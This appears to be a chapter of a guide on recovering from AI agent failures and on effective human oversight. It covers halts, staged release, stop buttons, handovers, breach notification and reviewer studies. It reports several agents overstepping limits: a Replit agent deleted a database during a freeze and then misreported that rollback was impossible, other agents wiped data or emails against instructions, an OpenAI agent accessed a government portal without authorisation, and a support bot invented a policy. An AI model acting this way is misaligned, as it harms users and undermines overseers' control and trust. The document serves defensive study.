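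More autonomous agents may also fail in new ways. All 12 types of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, which suggests that the list will remain useful as agents do more. But about two thirds of the cases involved low autonomy, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger share of high-autonomy cases might have produced different categories.

There is little evidence that any of these methods reduces harm from AI systems. The studies measured confidence, the number and quality of the risks people listed, fouls in field exercises and practitioners' opinions of a tool. None compared the harm done by AI systems developed with one of these methods to the harm done by similar systems developed without it.

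Such a comparison would be difficult because serious incidents are rare. If one project in 50 had a serious incident and premortems cut that to one in 100, researchers would need about 2,300 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could run a cheaper experiment by giving teams an agent with known faults and counting how many each method uncovers, much as Gallop and Bischoff did with the torpedo. This would show which method finds more faults, but not whether companies fix them.

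## What should happen when the AI gets it wrong?

The team will face some failures that no premortem predicted and others that it predicted but never fixed. A recovery plan sets out who does what when either kind happens. Much of the plan has to be in place before the failure. For example, an engineer can restore a deleted customer account only if someone has already backed it up.

### Limits and halts

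In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit, whose tools build software from a description. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, but it then deleted his company's production database, which holds live data. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze".

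The freeze was only an instruction, and no limit on access stopped the agent from changing live data. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so it may still break the prohibition. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), he said that Replit was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risking live code.

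A limit also has to match what the agent's access permits. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but that also permitted deleting data. Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, so someone would have had to find and remove that permission beforehand.

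When work requires actions that a general limit would forbid, the agent should stop before any irreversible one. An action is reversible if someone can undo it with known and acceptable effort and expense. Archiving an account is reversible, while deleting its last copy, paying a stranger or disclosing private data usually isn't. An agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records without an approval step, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. The export was irreversible because the firm could not take the information back, even though nothing was missing from its database.

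As with the freeze, the halt should be built into the tool and not just be an instruction to the agent. A database can block account deletions until a second person enters a code, even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions. A delay can also help, and it doesn't require anyone's approval. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. The office could similarly hold the agent's emails to customers for an hour.

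### Noticing the failure

Some AI failures are obvious, but many look like success. Lovable, a tool that builds applications from descriptions, produced a login check with reversed logic, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

Mistakes with the customer accounts could go unnoticed just as easily, because a subscriber who never logs in may not realize for a long time that her account is gone. The company could set an alarm for any activity on an archived account, such as a login, a payment or a message to customer service. Such activity suggests that the account was not inactive, and the alarm would work even if nobody had thought of payments when defining "inactive".

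Staged release, which means applying a change to a small part first, gives such an alarm time to work. Suppose 260 of the 3,412 accounts on the agent's list made a payment last month, and the agent first archives 100 accounts picked at random from the list. That batch will contain about eight of the 260. If their monthly payments fall evenly across the month, the chance that at least one arrives within a week and sets off the alarm is more than 80%. The company then has about eight subscribers to restore instead of 260. The batch should be random because a batch of the oldest accounts, for example, might contain no subscribers.

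In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped this stage and sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the fault had affected about 8.5 million machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages.

### Stopping the agent

Yan's example of a safety researcher whose agent would not stop deleting her emails refers to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox after it had done well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting emails anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the Mac mini hosting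 the agent and shut it down there.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses the earlier part of a long session, and details can disappear. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, which is probably why the problem had not appeared during weeks of good results.

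How much she lost is less clear. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, whereas the database entry describes an attempt to delete emails.

The agent was able to delete emails even though its task was only to suggest deletions, and Yue had no way to stop it from where she was. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes a screenshot in which the agent apologized, admitted breaking her rule and promised that "It won't happen again." Unlike Replit's separate databases, this promise leaves the agent with the same powers as before, and the agent could lose the promise in the same way it lost the original instruction.

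A reliable stop therefore should not depend on the agent reading a message. Cohoon notes that usability specialists have asked for "clearly marked exits" for more than 35 years, and a stop button is the obvious one for an agent. In the office, any employee could press the button from a phone to withdraw the agent's access to the customer database, which would halt every copy of the agent at once. The button should also cancel queued work. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it could not bring back those who had already left.

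People also need time to reach the button. If the employee takes five minutes to notice a problem and react, an agent that archives one account every 36 seconds will archive about eight more in that time. Without a speed limit, it may finish the whole list before the employee reacts.

### Undoing the damage

Once the agent has stopped, the company can start restoring what the agent changed. The methods differ in how much they restore and what else they undo.

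| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Keeps a copy of the whole database at one moment | A full restore loses everything that happened since |
| Checkpoint | Saves the state just before the agent takes a step | Going back also removes good work done after it |
| Archive | Hides records instead of deleting them | The company keeps personal data for longer |

For the customer accounts, the differences matter most if the company finds the mistake late. Restoring a three-week-old backup would bring back the subscribers but erase three weeks of orders. An engineer could copy only the missing accounts from the backup, but that takes longer and may leave links to invoices broken. The company can restore the 260 subscribers from an archive and leave the other accounts where they are.

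Checkpoints work best soon after a mistake. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverts the user's edits, the agent's edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. Going back ten minutes loses little, but a user who would have to go back two weeks may prefer to repair the damage by hand.

A recovery method also has to work when someone needs it, and that person has to know it exists. After deleting Lemkin's database, the Replit agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version. His posts in LatestLY show that he tried it anyway and it worked. Software engineer Jack Vanlightly calls it lucky that Lemkin went against the agent's advice. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up data that was still there. The agent that caused the damage should not be the only source of advice on repairing it, so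 the company needs written instructions that a person has tested. According to NDTV, Masad pointed out that Replit already had backups and a one-click restore. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review of what had happened.

Backups must also be stored where the agent cannot delete them. PocketOS had backups, but the agent deleted them too. In another case described by Wang and colleagues, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing temporary files for one project when it deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers cannot add undo to an interface afterwards, because undo works only if the agent's actions preserve what is needed to reverse them.

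The company also has to keep copies for longer than it takes to discover a mistake. Ninety days is enough for monthly subscribers, since each should set off the alarm within about a month. But only about a quarter of annual subscribers would make a payment in any ninety days. If it has annual subscribers, a thirteen-month archive is safer, provided that the company still erases customers' data on request and that privacy law allows it to keep the rest that long.

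### Effects that nobody can undo

Some mistakes affect people outside the company, and restoring a database does not reverse those effects. At the software company Cursor, an AI support agent that signed itself "Sam" told customers that a login fault was the result of a company policy that did not exist. Customers complained publicly, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor could correct the statement, but that would not undo its effect on customers who had already read it.

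In such cases the company can only compensate. In 1987, computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long database job into steps and giving each step a compensating action in advance. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Cancelling a booking compensates for making it but may not restore everything, because another customer may have been turned away in the meantime.

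Compensation can be impossible even for a small loss. Wang and colleagues recorded a case in which an agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The member had no connection with the agent or its user.

The order of the steps can reduce the number of effects that need compensation. If the agent emails 3,412 customers to say it has closed their accounts and then archives the accounts, a wrong list will upset 260 subscribers before anyone can check it. If it archives the accounts first and sends the emails only after a week without an alarm, the company can correct most mistakes before customers hear of them. The team should also write the apology and decide on refunds in advance, because people write poor apologies under pressure.

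### Graceful degradation

While people repair the damage, the company still needs some of what the agent did. Graceful degradation keeps a smaller, safer service running in the meantime. The office agent could have four levels of service:

1. It archives accounts in batches.
2. It archives only accounts that a person has checked.
3. It prepares lists but changes nothing.
4. It is off, and employees use a saved search to do the urgent cases themselves.

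An alarm could move the agent straight from the first level to the third, but a person would have to decide whether to return it to a higher level. Without such levels, the company has to either keep running a faulty agent or shut it down. When the design company Figma found that its Make Design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, it switched off the whole feature. Wang and colleagues found that controls tended to offer full operation or shutdown, with little in between.

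The agent also needs a rule for missing information. If the billing system is down, the agent might find no payments for any customer and treat them all as inactive. It should instead move to the third level and tell the employee why. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way applies here, because an employee who doesn't know that the payment data is missing will trust the list as usual.

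Stopping the agent is not always safe, because halting in the middle of a batch may leave some customers without access while the system still charges them. Engineers can avoid this by having the system make either all the changes to an account or none. A fallback can also overload people. An employee who can check 40 accounts a day, five days a week, will need about 17 weeks to check 3,412, so the fallback should cover only urgent cases.

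### Handing over to a person

An employee who takes over from the agent first has to regain situation awareness. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from automated driving. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. People's accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from automation.

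An employee probably needs longer to take over office work than a driver needs to take over a car, because the state of a database isn't visible at a glance. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber studied 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that programmers started editing within a minute of returning to their work in only about one session in ten. Those programmers were resuming their own work, whereas the employee would be taking over the agent's work. These studies support allowing minutes rather than seconds for a handover, but they don't support an exact figure, because none of them measured a handover from an AI agent.

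Hospitals have better evidence on what a handover should contain. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied a programme called I-PASS at nine hospitals. Doctors going off shift told their replacements how ill each patient was, what had happened so far, what remained to be done, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeated the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% and handovers took no longer. The programme also included training, and the researchers compared periods before and after it began, so the checklist may not explain the whole drop in errors.

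Adapted to the office, a usable handover would contain:

- what went wrong, and how soon someone must act
- what the agent has changed, what it has left alone and what is still waiting to run
- what the employee can still undo, how, and until when
- which decision the employee has to make
- what could go wrong next, and whom to call

Pending tasks are easy to forget. Wang and colleagues describe a trading agent whose pending instructions nobody saw until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

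The facts should come from the database's log, because the Replit agent's account of what Lemkin could recover was wrong. The employee should write one sentence about the current state, such as "412 accounts archived, none deleted, emails on hold", and an engineer should confirm it. This serves the same purpose as the incoming doctor's repetition. The stop should also freeze everything, so that nothing gets worse while the employee spends ten minutes reading.

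### Telling the people affected

The people harmed may not know that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had given it a research question about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

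| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |

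OpenAI discovered the access only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It then took four weeks to tell the government. Its email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the access nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

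The email was also wrong about credentials. It said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed them. In a later statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records. An agency needs to know quickly if its credentials were accessed so that it can replace them.

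At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted, "Our response here was not good enough". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he added that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI said it would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates. It was also reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025 and would add monitoring during training.

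A company can send a short first notice saying what it knows, what it is still checking and when it will write again. There are reasons to wait, since an early warning may be wrong, alarm people needlessly or take staff away from repairs, but OpenAI's first message was inaccurate even after four weeks. Under European Union data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, and it can similarly supply the details in stages. The law counts accidental loss of personal data as a breach, so deleting paying customers' accounts could qualify.

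The Australian government moved towards similar duties. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

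A reporting deadline only helps if someone reads the notice. The sender should address it to a named security contact and telephone if nobody replies, and the recipient needs someone on duty to receive it. Having an incident response plan does not guarantee that either will happen. In an audit by the Australian National Audit Office that covered Services Australia, 82% of the government's non-corporate bodies rated themselves as having one.

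### Responsibility and learning

Cohoon writes that people remain accountable for outcomes when they use AI, but that principle does not specify which people. Wang and colleagues argue that whoever configured the agent is partly responsible when the failure depended on what a person could see, stop or undo. If an administrator gave the agent power to delete and the employee who approved the action saw only a database command, managers who blame and retrain the employee would leave the main cause in place.

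The review should therefore record how the agent was set up as well as what it did. Wang and colleagues would include how independently the agent was working, whether anyone could undo the outcome and who was harmed. The company should add a deadline for each change and a test to show that the change works. For example, the engineer could expand the set of invented test customers to include an annual subscriber who never logs in, then run the agent again.

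Reviews that change nothing are common enough to plan for. Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours in December 2025. Wang and colleagues report that this was at least the second such disruption within months, and that stricter review requirements came only afterwards.

### A recovery plan for the customer accounts

The company should rehearse this plan with the employees who would have to use it, on a copy of the database and during an ordinary working afternoon. The time limits are suggestions and should change if people cannot meet them in the rehearsal.

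| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The agent can read customer data and archive accounts. It cannot delete accounts or reach the backups. | Administrator |
| Test | Before the first run, restore ten archived test accounts using the written instructions. | Engineer |
| Release in stages | Archive 100 random accounts and wait a week. Then archive up to 500 a day, spread evenly over working hours. | Agent, with the employee's approval |
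| Halt | Hold emails to customers until a week after archiving. Delete nothing permanently for 13 months, and then only after billing has checked the list. Handle customers' own requests for erasure separately. | Billing manager |
| Detect | Any login, payment or message involving an archived account sets off an alarm and limits the agent to preparing lists. | Automatic alarm, which alerts the employee |
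| Stop | Press the button that withdraws the agent's database access and cancels waiting work. Nobody needs permission to press it. | Anyone in the office |
| Hand over | Within 30 minutes, take the list of changes from the database log and agree on one sentence describing the current state. | Employee and engineer |
| Undo | Restore all accounts with recent activity within four hours, then check the rest of the batch. | Engineer |
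| Tell | Contact affected customers within a day, correct any wrong emails and refund payments for lost service. Notify the regulator within 72 hours if the law requires it. | Customer service manager |
| Learn | Within two weeks, record the cause, change the setup and repeat the test. The agent returns to archiving only after it passes. | Administrator, with the employee present |

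## When is a human worth keeping in the loop, and what does that person need?

The recovery plan gives the office employee several jobs, including approving batches, reacting to alarms and taking over from the agent. Each job is worth the employee's time only if it improves the result. In many experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two working together, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

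### Average performance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

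People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone. The size of this gap depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
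| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

One of the studies illustrates the last two rows. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

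A rough calculation for the hotel reviews shows how good that judgement has to be. It assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and that people keep any answer on which both agree. On those assumptions, people disagree with the AI about 48% of the time, and the AI is right in 69% of those disagreements. To improve on the AI, people would have to pick the right side in more than 69% of them. Their joint accuracy with the AI, 69% across all reviews, implies that they did so in only about 60%.

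Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their results were promising but too few to be conclusive.

These experiments ended before most of today's AI systems existed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) nevertheless finds the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It covers 420 peer-reviewed papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

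Removing outliers reduces that loss to −0.20, and the margins of error of the two analyses overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

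In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations, which had made no difference in the 2024 analysis, were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) suggests that some of the loss may come from how researchers run the experiments. People need feedback on results to learn when an AI is wrong, so an experiment that withholds it may underestimate what an experienced team could do.

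For the customer accounts, this favours having the employee settle the definition of "inactive" and leaving the search to the agent.

### Why keep a person if average accuracy falls?

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that including people in decisions such as cancer diagnosis or bail may still make sense even if the AI is more accurate on average, as long as people reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. Their data do not test this argument, but a calculation with invented figures shows when it would hold.

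Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and makes one mistake that costs $100,000. A reviewer spends $1,000 worth of time checking the cases and causes 30 new mistakes, costing $100 each, by wrongly overruling the system. The reviewer therefore costs $4,000 and lowers accuracy by three percentage points. The review is still worthwhile if the chance of catching the expensive mistake is above 4%. If that mistake costs only $10,000, the chance has to be above 40%.

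A reviewer's value depends on catching mistakes that cheaper safeguards miss. The testers in Anthropic's trial refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and a reviewer who did as well would be worthwhile in the $100,000 case. But the testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If the company already had such a check, its expected loss would be about $11,000, and a reviewer who cost $4,000 would save less than $600.

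People can catch a system's errors when they have information it lacks. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. The researchers reported that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the case, whereas an employee who sees only a database command has little to compare it with.

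A person is also worth keeping in the loop because some decisions depend on values. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that people are better than AI at applying ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging unusual cases. An accuracy score is little help in deciding whether a company should close a seriously ill customer's account. The company can turn many of its values into rules beforehand, but somebody has to deal with the cases the rules don't cover.

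This supports giving people responsibility for exceptions and appeals more than for bulk approvals. Someone answering a customer's letter will learn that the customer is in hospital, which someone approving a list of 3,412 accounts would miss. A person's values can also be worse than the system's. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of university admissions, who could overrule the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

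Accountability is a third reason. Customers who lose their accounts should be able to get an explanation and a remedy from someone, and an AI system cannot take responsibility for providing either. But naming a person to answer for a decision does not improve the decision. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the decision and had contributed less to the crash than those who had one. A company that wants an employee to take responsibility must therefore give that employee a meaningful choice.

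### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, whose team combined psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, set out what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power** means that the person can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that does nothing gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections.
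- **Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to choose well. The person needs to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do.
- **Self-control** means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** mean that the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected.

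Three of these conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) make a person morally responsible, on the account Sterz and colleagues use. They sum up their proposal as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Fitting intentions are also necessary because someone can be fully responsible for a decision and still want the wrong outcome.

The employee in the office meets the first condition, because refusing a request stops the agent. But a request that shows only a database command gives the employee little epistemic access, and handling thirty requests in one afternoon weakens self-control. If the manager wants the customer list cleared by Friday, the employee may also want to approve any request that clears it. A better screen alone would not solve the last two problems.

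Oversight needs all four conditions at once, so it can fail often even if each condition rarely fails. If each held 90% of the time and failures were unrelated, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In practice the failures are related, since a tired employee also reads less, so the figure could be higher.

Sterz and colleagues' account is conceptual and does not settle how much of each condition is enough. They accept that words such as "sufficient" are vague, and defend this by pointing out that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A company could work out how much is enough for its own case by measuring how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

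Some measures improve one condition but weaken another. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, which improves their epistemic access. But if they must write a report only when they overrule the system, they may stop overruling it. The office could avoid this by asking for a one-sentence explanation of every decision.

Good intentions are the hardest condition to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. That would mean showing the employee what happened after each decision, such as how many subscribers kept their accounts because someone noticed a mistake.

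### Do people lose their skills?

A person can meet all four conditions when the company installs an AI system and stop meeting some of them later. Bainbridge's concern that operators lose skills they no longer use applies especially to epistemic access, because someone who has forgotten how to do a task may not recognise when the AI does it badly.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a 2025 study at four centres in Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

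*Augmentation or erosion* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

This would be a serious loss, since doctors who miss an adenoma miss a chance to prevent cancer. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall, in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

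A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
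|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance without AI changed significantly from start to end. The doctors apparently hadn't lost skill or learnt anything lasting from the software.

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The Polish doctors also worked without AI at centres where it was still part of routine practice, whereas the Norwegian doctors were in a phase when AI was no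 longer available. Perhaps people become less attentive when they expect help to return, but neither study tested this.

These studies justify checking whether skills fade in other work rather than assuming that they do. The office could ask an employee to list inactive accounts by hand before introducing the agent and again six months later, then compare the lists to see whether the employee still thinks of the schools that go quiet every summer.

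### An inventory of ways to support the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents degrades the ability to oversee them, and they list countermeasures. Developers would provide some, and the organisations that use the agents others. The table applies the main ones to the office.

| Measure | What the office would do | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The employee writes down roughly how many accounts should be on the list before seeing it | Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI advice about food |
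| Planted errors | A harmless bad list arrives among the real requests | Airports already test their X-ray screeners with images of fake weapons |
| Rotation | Two employees take turns at approving and at other work | Monitoring is tiring, and people lose concentration |
| Practice without AI | Once a month, the employee draws up part of the list by hand | Unused skills may fade, though the colonoscopy studies disagree |
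| Separation of roles | Someone from billing approves the list instead of the team that wants it cleared | People have less reason to object when they benefit from approval |

Mitchell and colleagues did not test the inventory, and they do not claim that any single measure is enough. Earlier research supports some items more strongly than others. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported that people in a flight simulation were better at noticing automation failures after doing the automated task by hand for a while. That supports both rotation and practice, but a flight simulation lasts hours and office work goes on for years, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether an hour of practice a month is enough.

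Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. These questions should stay rare, because the friction they add can itself cause approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions in one batch and using automated checks for properties that need no human judgement.

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, test reviewers the same way as the fake deletion request suggested after the Boeing crashes. They also make bad requests more common, which may itself keep reviewers alert.

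Planting a few errors gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If an employee catches five out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. A small office should pool results across reviewers and over several months, and treat each miss as a reason to examine the screen and the workload. The employee's score alone would be too uncertain to justify a warning or a bonus.

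Other measures track how reviewers behave. If review times fall while approvals stay constant, reviewers may have stopped reading, or they may have become quicker at easy cases. Mitchell and colleagues propose two new measures. One would record whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. The other would check whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which could mean that the agent is adapting to weak oversight. These two measures have less support than the others, so a company should test either one before relying on it.

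Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is also workplace surveillance. An employer could reuse the data to rank or dismiss staff. The measures could also stop working once people treat them as targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If employees know that approving a list in under a minute counts against them, they can leave it open for two minutes without reading it.

The company can reduce both problems by telling staff what it records, reporting results only for the team as a whole, deleting individual records quickly and keeping them out of performance reviews. Planted errors need less data than continuous tracking because the company records only the responses to its tests. But these limits work only if staff trust the company to keep to them, and an employee who expects punishment for a missed test may start refusing everything that looks unusual.

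Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools, such as explanations and activity logs, are necessary but not enough, because no interface can prevent fatigue from a long session or give an untrained reviewer the right expertise. They also disagree that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's approval cannot replace oversight if tired people give the approval. A company could accept that argument and still remove reviewers from a task once other evidence shows that they add nothing.

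### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The agent that cleans up customer accounts would probably not count as high-risk.

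The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each catch half of the false matches would together catch 75% if their mistakes were unrelated, but fewer if both found the same faces hard to tell apart.

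Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find that the two articles cover causal power and epistemic access well and self-control partly. Little in the law corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because it concerns actions rather than motives, though its penalties give companies a reason to comply.

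Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. The article mentions understanding the output but not the input, which can matter just as much, and it names automation bias but not exhaustion, motivation or other biases. Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed it.

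The Act requires human review to be effective but does not specify how many mistakes a reviewer must catch. Technical standards are meant to supply that detail, and courts will have to decide what counts as effective.

An amending law delayed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies could use the extra time to find out whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

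Monitoring the reviewers may create a further duty, because the Act generally treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents" that would watch for signs of declining oversight. An employer that used one to assess its staff might have to appoint someone to oversee the agent.

### Do oversight rules protect people or flawed systems?

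Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The rules then give false reassurance. An agency can introduce an unreliable or unjust algorithm and defend it by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

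Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case. Under this approach, the office would test whether employees catch bad lists before relying on their approval, and would abandon the agent if neither people nor other safeguards could make it safe.

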